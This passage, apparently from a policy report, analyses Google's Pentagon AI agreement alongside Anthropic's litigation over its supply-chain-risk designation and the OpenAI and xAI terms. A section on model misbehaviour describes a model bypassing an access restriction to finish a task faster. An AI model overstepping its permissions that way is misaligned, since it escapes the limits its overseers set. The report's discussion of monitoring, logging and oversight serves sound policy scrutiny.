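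Turner proposes tying the permitted uses to the type of installation. If a government wanted to use the model for targeting or analysing individuals, the model would have to run in the company's cloud or on customer premises with a permanent connection to the company. The company would keep monitoring tools and cleared staff there, and would have to be technically able to suspend a user within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. If the customer blocked monitoring or audits, the company would suspend the service within 15 days unless it got its access back.

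On fully isolated systems, where the company can't watch or intervene, the framework allows only uses such as translation, logistics and predicting when equipment needs repair. For these uses, the company would supply only models built for one task, with other abilities removed as thoroughly as researchers can manage, under licences that expire after 12 months. Turner accepts that a determined customer might restore the missing abilities, but his standard is that doing so should not be worth the effort or expense.

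A seven-member review body inside the company would check contracts against the rules. At least four members would come from AI research and two from the teams that sell to or work with governments, with one outside expert in a subject such as the law of war. The body would have ten working days to review a sensitive contract, and could take ten more. It could not block the contract, because the chief scientist or the chief executive could go ahead despite its objections after explaining why in writing. The company's AI staff would learn from a yearly report how often this had happened.

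Turner tried to make this work despite official secrecy. Two or three members with top secret clearances would read the classified details and give the others an unclassified summary, for instance of whether a system meets the standard for human control. If a contract required "all lawful use", the cleared members and the company's chief lawyer would also have to see the government's legal reasoning for each intended use.

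The Pentagon would object most strongly to the power of suspension, because it would let a company cut off military users within 72 hours, which is what Michael warned against. In a footnote, Turner sensibly allows the company to restrict particular functions instead when a full suspension would endanger people, but the company would still make the decision. The government would also be reluctant to show legal opinions, like the one on the boat strikes, to a supplier's review body.

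The framework's rule on isolated systems would forbid installing Gemini for the Pentagon on hardware that has no connection to Google, even for translation, because Gemini is a general-purpose model. Google could have complied by running a connected classified data centre itself. Otherwise, it would have had to turn down most of what the Pentagon wanted to buy.

The plan for unclassified summaries is also optimistic. Turner argues that the government has no authority to classify them because they would be the company's own professional judgments. But saying that a targeting system fails the human-control standard reveals that the system exists, which may itself be secret. The framework offers an outside lawyer to any cleared member who runs into this problem, but the member would still be the one risking prosecution.

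Some people will object that a review body without a veto is too weak, because the chief executive could override it every time and the yearly count would matter only if employees were willing to protest. Turner made the body advisory to give Google's leaders less reason to reject it, with one exception. Nobody could remove the monitoring tools without the body's approval, although the company could loosen content filters through its normal process.

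This distinction between filters and monitoring is probably the most useful idea in the document, and it doesn't depend on the rest. The Pentagon could use a version of Gemini that answers detailed questions about explosives and still keep a full record of who asked them. Government inspectors could hold that record if the Pentagon refused to let Google see it. Google's reported duty to adjust its safety settings would not obviously conflict with keeping the record, unless "safety settings" includes logging.

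Google never gave the proposal a full answer. Turner sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that some junior staff looked at it but the senior staff never replied.

Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles, EconoTimes reported. Google can learn from such a review what a customer is allowed to do, which is nearly everything under an any-lawful-use clause, but it would need some of the access described above to see what the customer actually does.

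### Misbehaviour by the model itself

A model can also go wrong even when its user does nothing improper. The district court's order notes that models like Claude can give responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk is higher when a model acts on its own with little supervision. For example, a model asked to gather files for a report might bypass an access restriction because that is the quickest way to finish.

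Developers look for this kind of behaviour in records of what their models do, including the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Reading these records well takes training. Turner worries that on an isolated network, Google's specialists can't see the records and the military may have nobody qualified to read them. He wants the government to develop the expertise itself, and isn't asking for Google to read the military's work.

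The Pentagon has less reason to resist this than other kinds of oversight, because it would be monitoring the model to protect itself and no outsider would need access. Michael made part of the case for it in his memo, where he described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned about running a "black box" with hidden biases. He was writing about Anthropic, but the government later conceded in court that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other model of its kind, which would include Gemini.

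Testing before installation catches some of these problems, but it works best on situations the testers thought of. A model that performs well on sample tasks may still behave differently in a real crisis with unfamiliar data. The Pentagon would need people to keep checking the model after installation, and neither the Pentagon nor Google has said who, if anyone, does that for Gemini.

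## How Google's terms compare with those of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic

Google calls its Pentagon agreement industry-standard, while Axios reported in the week of the signing that it was more permissive than OpenAI's. Both descriptions could be partly right. Google, OpenAI and xAI all accepted a general permission for lawful uses, so any real differences are in their other terms.

The evidence about the companies' terms is uneven. OpenAI chose which of its clauses to publish and presumably picked ones that reflect well on it. Most of what the public knows about Google's terms comes from one unnamed person. Anthropic's demands appear in court records. The public knows hardly anything about xAI's contract.

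### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had loosened its rules considerably for them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance while the company's limits on surveillance and weapons were in force. The Pentagon's files contain no record of a supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

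The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From early December to early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language.

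Amodei objected to the weapons use mainly because he thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer weakens the later charge that Anthropic was trying to force its terms on the military, because help with switching would have made those terms easier to refuse.

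The Pentagon and Anthropic came fairly close to a deal. According to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*, which draws on reporting by The Atlantic and The New York Times, the Pentagon first offered to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous killing, but with qualifiers such as "as appropriate". It eventually agreed to remove the qualifiers, but still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data on Americans, such as location records, card transactions and web searches. Michael gave a different account, saying that Anthropic's wording would have stopped Pentagon staff from searching LinkedIn or using public databases to recruit people.

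Google's reported clause allows autonomous weapons with "appropriate" human oversight, the kind of qualifier that Anthropic refused. If The Atlantic's account is right, the Pentagon was willing to drop such wording in February. Google might therefore have been able to get a clause without the qualifier in April, though probably not a restriction on bulk data.

Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he meant this as most people would understand it, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted what the Pentagon wanted to do. But the disagreement over bulk data suggests the Pentagon uses "mass surveillance" more narrowly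 than Anthropic did. The Pentagon also objected on principle to a supplier setting such limits at all.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent because they treated Claude as both dangerous and essential.

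Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have required Amazon, which does a lot of federal work, to cut ties with a company in which it had invested billions of dollars.

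### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth's formal determination on 3 March rested on two laws. Section 3252, passed in 2011, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and covers risks from "any person". Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law, so Anthropic needed two cases. It filed both on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

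On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary ruling in Anthropic's favour, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The ruling stopped the government from acting on the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. The administration appealed. On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied Section 3252.

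Lin's evidence of motive came mostly from the government's behaviour. Hegseth had proposed treating Claude as essential to national security only days before declaring Anthropic a threat to it. Just after the designation, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract and told the company "we are very close here". By August, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo, which Michael produced after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging.

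Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. Her ruling therefore restricted how the government could punish a company for insisting on limits on its model, but didn't give Anthropic or Google a right to sell the Pentagon a model with those limits.

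Thayer (2026) criticises Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. This uncertainty is a good reason to replace the supplier, but it hardly explains why a contractor with no military use for Claude should also have to stop using it.

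The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April three of its judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Google signed its amendment 19 days later, when Anthropic was winning in one court and losing in the other.

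At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply equally to Gemini. If the case had depended on them alone, the Pentagon could have given any AI company the supply-risk label.

Michael told a conference in September that this was the more important of the two cases and that he expected a ruling in "the next month or two", Vincent reported. The ruling came about two weeks later, on 25 September. Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

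Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" and "deny" in the 2018 law. Under that law, a supply chain risk includes the risk that somebody will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to "deny" its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave both verbs their plain dictionary meaning, under which to manipulate something is to arrange or control it skilfully and to deny is to decline to grant. On that reading, an openly stated contract limit can meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk if the supplier is willing and able to enforce it.

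This reading does not require a bad motive. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had argued that it could not reach a deployed model. The judges replied that it shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". They also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more AI regulation.

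Henderson thought that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so requires deliberate deception. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which supports the majority by suggesting that the others don't need malice. But Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better, since customers rarely need protection from a restriction they have read and can refuse. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own.

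CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thinks the ruling turns a defence against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. That is possible, although the secretary must still find a significant risk to designate a supplier, and courts can review his reasons.

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. The two courts differ on motive, but they reviewed different measures. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it explains much less about an order telling contractors to stop all business with the company.

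On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and so does Lin's ruling against the other designation.

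### What OpenAI agreed to

Michael called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 25 February, two days before Anthropic's deadline. They had a rough framework within a day, according to Understanding AI. OpenAI announced its agreement a few hours after the deadline. Altman, who later described the deal as "definitely rushed", said the Pentagon had agreed not to use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

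This sounded like the terms the Pentagon had just refused Anthropic, but the clauses OpenAI published are much narrower. Under them, the Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. Anthropic wanted exceptions that would have barred some lawful uses.

The weapons clause bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This rules out very little, because Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The clause also usefully requires rigorous testing before anyone deploys AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system, though the Pentagon's own directive already calls for testing.

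The original surveillance clause was similar. It banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only "as consistent with" a list of existing laws and orders. Understanding AI points out that those rules were already in force when the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called the contract's guardrails "not really operative except as window dressing".

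Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, assured the public that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercially available data at scale. She seems to have been wrong, since the Defense Intelligence Agency had already bought phone location data without warrants.

OpenAI published stronger terms on 2 March. The Pentagon accepted that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially bought data. The company also said the contract excluded military intelligence agencies such as the NSA.

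*Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) argues that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could remove much of the benefit of OpenAI's terms. Agencies that buy large datasets usually say that Americans' records are in them incidentally. US Special Operations Command, for example, bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one percent of those users were American, the military obtained the movements of 980,000 Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

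Laperruque also warns that the government uses "surveillance" to mean only collecting data, not searching it afterwards. This objection is weaker against the March wording, because the addendum expressly mentions the "use" of bought data. His point about intent is harder to answer. He calls the exclusion of the intelligence agencies meaningful but asks what would stop them from having another part of the Pentagon run a task for them.

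OpenAI relies on more than these clauses. It says it will run the models only in the cloud, keep "full discretion" over its safety stack (the filters and other safeguards around a model), and involve its own security-cleared staff. It also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. These claims could matter more than the wording on surveillance and weapons, because a filter can block a request that the contract permits.

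Tillipman asks what happens when one of OpenAI's filters blocks a lawful use. The Pentagon could cite the phrase "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI could cite its discretion. OpenAI has not published the language that would settle this. Tillipman finds it ironic that the Pentagon rejected Anthropic for trying to constrain the Pentagon's use of AI, then made a deal that appears to give OpenAI significant operational control. Either the Pentagon objected less to a supplier's control than it claimed, or OpenAI has less control than its announcement suggests.

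OpenAI says its contract freezes certain laws and policies. The published text gives this some support because it cites the January 2023 version of the autonomous weapons directive by date, but Tillipman considers that inconclusive without the rest of the contract. If OpenAI is right, Hegseth's planned rewrite of the directive would not loosen the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract. Google's reported clause does not mention the directive, so the rewrite could more easily change what counts as "appropriate" oversight of Gemini.

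### What the released contract records add

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract records through a freedom of information lawsuit and reported on them in September. The records cover the July 2025 agreements with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and later amendments. The government heavily redacted many of the records. They include only one agreement for classified networks, OpenAI's. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent records, which would include Google's April amendment.

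The 2025 agreements gave the four companies much the same duties. Biddle describes an information-sharing provision under which the Pentagon could give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, each company would comment on Pentagon strategy and give briefings on how its models performed and where the technology was heading. Engineers and policy experts from all four would also join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which are game-like simulations of real situations.

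The companies also agreed to do "risk forecasting", or predicting what dangers their next models might pose. This could be valuable to the Pentagon, since a model's developers usually learn about its new abilities first. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and she wants independent assessors to do this work. Her criticism applies to all four companies.

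Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the records cast doubt on the limits OpenAI and Anthropic claim to have set, because the companies had already signed contracts to develop "autonomous systems". The records show that both companies worked more closely with the military than many people realised. But "autonomous systems" can include an uncrewed supply boat or a program that sorts reports, so agreeing to work on them doesn't contradict a refusal to power autonomous weapons.

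OpenAI's amendment is dated 27 February, the day the company announced its deal. Under the amendment, OpenAI will embed engineers with the military to help government staff install and use its system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region. OpenAI has presented its cleared staff as a safeguard, but the released description of their work is closer to technical support. They might notice misuse, and they would also make the system more useful to military planners.

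OpenAI's amendment has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. It could cover OpenAI's control over its safeguards or the Pentagon's supervision of the system. The released papers from Google and xAI have no such section. Outsiders can infer little from this about Google's current terms, because the papers don't include Google's classified amendment.

Two other documents in the release suggest that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize its models' refusals. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said that these were drafts the government had released by mistake, and that the final contract contained no such term. They may well be right, and the signed text would settle it. Even as drafts, the documents are decent evidence of what the Pentagon wanted from its suppliers, which makes it more believable that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings on request.

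### The four companies' terms

xAI reached its agreement on classified systems four days before OpenAI, but neither side has published any of the wording. Understanding AI describes the deal as putting few restrictions on military use. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was among the eight companies that Michael said had promised to allow all lawful uses. xAI could have accepted limits on surveillance or weapons in a side agreement or a policy document, but no report suggests that it did.

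Anthropic's column below describes the terms it insisted on and how the Pentagon used Claude before the break. Entries marked "reported" come from unnamed sources.

| | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "Any lawful government purpose" (reported) | "All lawful purposes", subject to existing protocols | All lawful uses, according to Michael; exact wording unknown | All lawful uses except two |
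| Surveillance | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, perhaps only where oversight is lacking (reported) | "Shall not be intentionally used for" domestic surveillance of Americans | Unknown | No mass surveillance of Americans |
| Weapons | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control (reported) | May not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | Unknown | No lethal autonomous warfare |
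| Control of safety settings | Google changes them at the government's request (reported) | OpenAI, by its own account | Unknown | Anthropic trained each version but couldn't change an installed one |
| Company staff | Unknown for classified work | Engineers embedded with the military | Unknown for classified work | Answered questions during testing; no role in operations |
| Is the text public? | No classified terms; redacted 2025 papers | Excerpts and a redacted amendment | No classified terms; redacted 2025 papers | Redacted 2025 papers; its demands appear in court records |

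### Whether Google's terms are weaker

Google's claim that its terms are industry-standard is well supported on permitted uses. OpenAI's permission refers to safety and oversight protocols, which might help OpenAI in a dispute, but also to operational requirements, which might help the Pentagon. Google's reported wording refers to any "government" purpose, while OpenAI's names the Department of War as the user. The difference would matter if another agency wanted to use the system under the same contract.

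Google's surveillance wording is weaker than OpenAI's. If the Pentagon wanted to map Americans' contacts from purchased phone records, OpenAI could object that its contract forbids deliberate tracking with commercially bought data. The Pentagon might answer that it was looking for foreign agents and that the Americans were incidental, or that the clause's opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", limit the ban to unlawful surveillance. OpenAI could lose that argument, but it would have a binding "shall not" to rely on.

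Google would have to rely on the phrase "should not", and the Pentagon could add that an analyst was overseeing the work. Anthropic's limit would have covered the case most directly, which is probably why bulk data was so hard to settle in its negotiations. OpenAI's March clause also omits the word "mass", so it could protect a single American whom the military deliberately tracks. The reported sentence in Google's contract doesn't cover the tracking of a single person.

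On weapons, Google's wording could be slightly better than OpenAI's. If the Pentagon wanted a model to choose targets for drones that attack without anyone's approval, and its policy allowed this, OpenAI's clause would not apply, because nothing would require human control. Google could at least object that they had agreed Gemini should not select targets without appropriate oversight. The Pentagon could ignore the objection, so in practice neither company could stop it. OpenAI could insist on proper testing first, whereas nobody has reported a similar duty in Google's contract.

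Even a clause that only repeats the law can be useful to a supplier. Tillipman explains that OpenAI generally could not sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but could treat the same conduct as a breach of its own contract and might then be able to terminate it. No report describes a comparable right for Google, though its contract could contain termination rights that the source did not mention. Google would also find it hard to claim a breach of a clause that has no binding verb.

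The terms differ most on safety settings. If a filter blocks a lawful request, Google reportedly has to loosen it when the Pentagon asks, whereas OpenAI says it can leave its filter in place. Axios based its comparison mainly on this difference, and its conclusion is reasonable if both accounts are accurate, but the account of Google's terms comes from a leak and the other is OpenAI's own. OpenAI would also need access to the classified system to update its filters there, and no independent source has confirmed that it has this access.

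OpenAI lists a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions, which has no known equivalent in Google's contract. OpenAI's limit might stop the Pentagon from letting a model revoke people's security clearances without human review. OpenAI told The Intercept that all three limits are in the signed agreement, but the excerpts it has published deal mainly with surveillance and weapons.

OpenAI claimed its terms had "better guarantees" than Anthropic's original contract. That is fair on enforcement if OpenAI does control its filters, because Anthropic could neither see nor block what the military did with Claude. But Anthropic's two limits on use were broader. A company that cares most about the wording would prefer Anthropic's terms, while one that expects the Pentagon to interpret any wording in its own favour might reasonably prefer OpenAI's.

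The September ruling makes OpenAI's position slightly awkward. If a supplier is a supply chain risk because it can control a product and deny some of its functions, OpenAI fits that description better than Anthropic did, since it can update its filters at any time. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms, so it is unlikely to designate the company a risk while they are on good terms. If Google must adjust its settings on request, it has less control for the Pentagon to object to, but it would face the same risk as OpenAI if it asked to regain some control.

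## The Pentagon's case for using several AI suppliers

The Pentagon depends less on one company's terms if another company's model can do the same work. Officials have made several versions of this argument to explain why they brought Google and seven other companies onto classified networks in 2026.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told CNBC in late April that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing" and that the Pentagon was seeing this "especially in software", according to TechRadar's *‘You don’t cook a Thanksgiving turkey in the microwave’*. On 1 May, the Pentagon promised in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* to build an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Emil Michael said later that month that his department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and never would be again, GovExec (2026) reported. In September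 he called relying on one model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", according to Vincent.

Vendor lock-in usually means that a customer stays with a supplier mainly because leaving would cost too much. A customer with only one supplier isn't necessarily locked in. An office that buys all its paper from one shop, for example, can easily switch to another. But a customer with eight AI suppliers can still be locked in to one of them for a particular job if its staff have built and tested everything around that company's model.

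The Pentagon had only one AI supplier for its classified systems, and switching away from Claude would have been difficult. Claude had been on classified networks since late 2024, and contractors such as Palantir, a defence software company, had built it into their own tools. The episode description for *Emil Michael* (2026), Michael's March interview on The a16z Show, refers to a "vendor-lock crisis" and traces it to contracts from the previous administration. Those contracts are only part of the explanation, because the Trump administration signed agreements with four AI companies in July 2025, and seven months later Claude was still the only model on the classified systems.

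### Three dangers of relying on one supplier

"Overreliance" can refer to the danger that a supplier's model will fall behind its competitors, that it will become unavailable, or that the supplier will set conditions on its use. Google's deal helps with all three dangers, but not equally.

Michael's September remarks were mainly about the risk of relying on a model that falls behind. He asked what would have happened if the Pentagon's only model had been "Gemini or some other model that hadn't kept up with the frontier", and said the leader in AI changes every month, maybe every week. With Gemini as one of several models, the Pentagon can use it for the tasks it does best and move work to other models when it falls behind. Michael said military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Vincent quotes no similar praise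 from him for Gemini.

The Pentagon weakened this protection by excluding Anthropic. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that senior NSA officials argued it would be far harder to fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems without Anthropic's Mythos model. The agency was still allowed to use the model. One recently departed official said that ending its use would have been "unilateral disarmament".

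Pentagon officials reply that the military has kept immediate access to the world's most advanced AI despite the ban. One said the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. That speed doesn't address the NSA's point, which was about what Mythos in particular could do.

A strong model is also of little use if it is poorly connected to people's work. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of API access, agents and a connection to email. Adding suppliers to the portal would not fix any of those problems.

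A model can become unavailable if its maker goes bankrupt, suffers a cyberattack or falls out with the government. Gemini is a good backup only if the Pentagon has already installed and approved it, and if it has spare computing capacity. If four suppliers each handle a quarter of the requests on a classified network and one fails, the other three must each handle a third. They can do this only if they were running at 75 percent of capacity or less. If they were running at 80 percent, about 6 percent of requests would go unanswered. An isolated network can't use machines in the public cloud, and Google's capacity for classified work was reportedly limited in April.

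Officials often describe the danger as a company suddenly switching off its model. Anthropic's lawsuits showed that it had no way to switch off an installed Claude, and the government, not Anthropic, ended the relationship. A supplier is more likely to withdraw slowly by no longer delivering new versions, and having other suppliers is a good protection against that.

Officials have complained most about conditions on use. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that soldiers would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). In March, the Pentagon held that a supplier must not insert itself into the chain of command, Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported. On 1 May, Michael called it "irresponsible"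 to rely on any one partner and immediately added that this partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted", Breaking Defense reported.

Google's deal reduces this danger the most, since Google agreed to allow any lawful use and reportedly gave up any veto. The terms matter more here than the number of suppliers, because one supplier that had accepted an any-lawful-use clause would set no more conditions than eight that had. The other seven suppliers mainly make it harder for Google to go back on its promise later.

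Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, protect the Pentagon better than Google's deal does against a supplier setting conditions or withdrawing. Michael said the new agreements included open-source providers for the first time. NVIDIA, for example, makes an open-weight model called Nemotron. Once the Pentagon has its own copy, it can retrain the model and keep running it whatever NVIDIA does. Open-weight models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones, which is a good reason to buy Gemini as well.

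### The move away from Claude

Hegseth announced on 27 February that Anthropic would have six months to hand its services over to another provider. The military was then using Claude in its operations in Iran. Stanley said on 17 March that just starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing replacement models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems in early June.

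On 10 September, about two weeks after Hegseth's six-month period ended, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. He said all the work on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and supporting targeting, had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not explain whether he was counting systems, users or requests, so the 90 percent is probably only a rough estimate.

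The Pentagon seems to have finished, or very nearly finished, replacing Anthropic's AI by early October. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS on 11 October that it had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). He said the department was now using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nemotron.

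Sankar would know about Maven, which his company runs, but he may know less about classified systems that Palantir has no part in. He also had a commercial reason to call the change painless. In the same interview, he said customers' ability to switch models was driving Palantir's growth. Still, his account fits Michael's forecast. If both are right, replacing Claude took six and a half to seven and a half months from Hegseth's order.

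Replacing Claude did not necessarily remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. The NSA was still using Mythos in August, and no later public report shows that it stopped. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the Pentagon's largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, but within a month the contractors heard that they could disregard this instruction for now.

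### What happens when one supplier refuses

Anthropic's refusal in February created more than six months of work for the Pentagon. A refusal by Google would now create much less, because the people building AI applications on the Pentagon's systems choose which model to use, according to Sankar. If Google objected to Gemini ranking targets without proper oversight, the application's operators could switch it to Grok. Even a binding clause on surveillance and weapons in Google's contract would then mostly affect which company's model the Pentagon used for those purposes.

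Using several suppliers on the terms the Pentagon demanded protects it against technical failure and takes away most of a single supplier's power to block a use by refusing it. Several companies could still have an effect by refusing the same use together, but they would have to coordinate with their competitors, and the Pentagon could still turn to open-weight models. People who think elected officials should set the limits on military AI will see this as a benefit, while those who hoped companies would restrain the government where Congress has not will see it as a loss.

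The Pentagon argues that it can't plan around refusals. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official said in February that there was a lot of grey area around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The official called it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. This argument is strong when a model refuses by mistake. For example, a military doctor might ask how to treat nerve agent poisoning, and the model might take the question for an attempt to make the poison. A second model would be useful in that case.

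Being able to switch models after a refusal is a problem when the refusal was right. If each of four models refuses a certain dangerous request nine times out of ten, someone with access to only one model gets an answer 10 percent of the time. Someone who tries all four gets at least one answer about 34 percent of the time, assuming the models' refusals are independent of each other. The real figure would probably be lower, since companies train their models in similar ways and the models tend to refuse the same things. But with several suppliers, the least cautious model largely determines what a persistent user can get. No supplier could tell from its own records that a user had tried other companies' models, so the Pentagon would have to check the records for all of them.

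### The costs of switching

A source close to Palantir said it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones", according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The surrounding work is slower, because staff have to disconnect the old model from each tool separately and the replacement has to pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

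People also have to unlearn habits they formed with the old model. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and regular users of Claude had learned by trial and error which answers to check. Kahn worries that they will trust the new model too much at first because they will be checking for Claude's mistakes instead of the new model's.

Using several models at once makes this work ongoing. An intelligence unit might have 60 routine tasks that it has set up and tested on one model. If retesting each task on another model takes three hours, switching takes 180 hours, or about a month of one person's time. Preparing the tasks for three additional models would take 540 hours, and the unit would have to repeat some of that testing whenever a company delivered a new version. The unit could save time by testing only its most important tasks, but it would still depend on the original model for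 the rest.

The next migration could be harder than this one. Kahn described Claude's role in March as closer to a chatbot than to an autonomous agent. It sat on top of existing software and could not trigger real-world actions, such as a weapon command. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Google and the other companies are for agents, which need permission to open files and run programs. Staff would have to set up and check those permissions again for a new agent.

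Officials accept some of this. Michael said in May that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on", but by September he said the transition had "been great". He and Sankar are probably right that it went better than many people expected, given that in February an official had predicted massive disruption. However, neither offered measurements, and extra mistakes by people learning a new model could easily go unnoticed.

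### How independent the suppliers are

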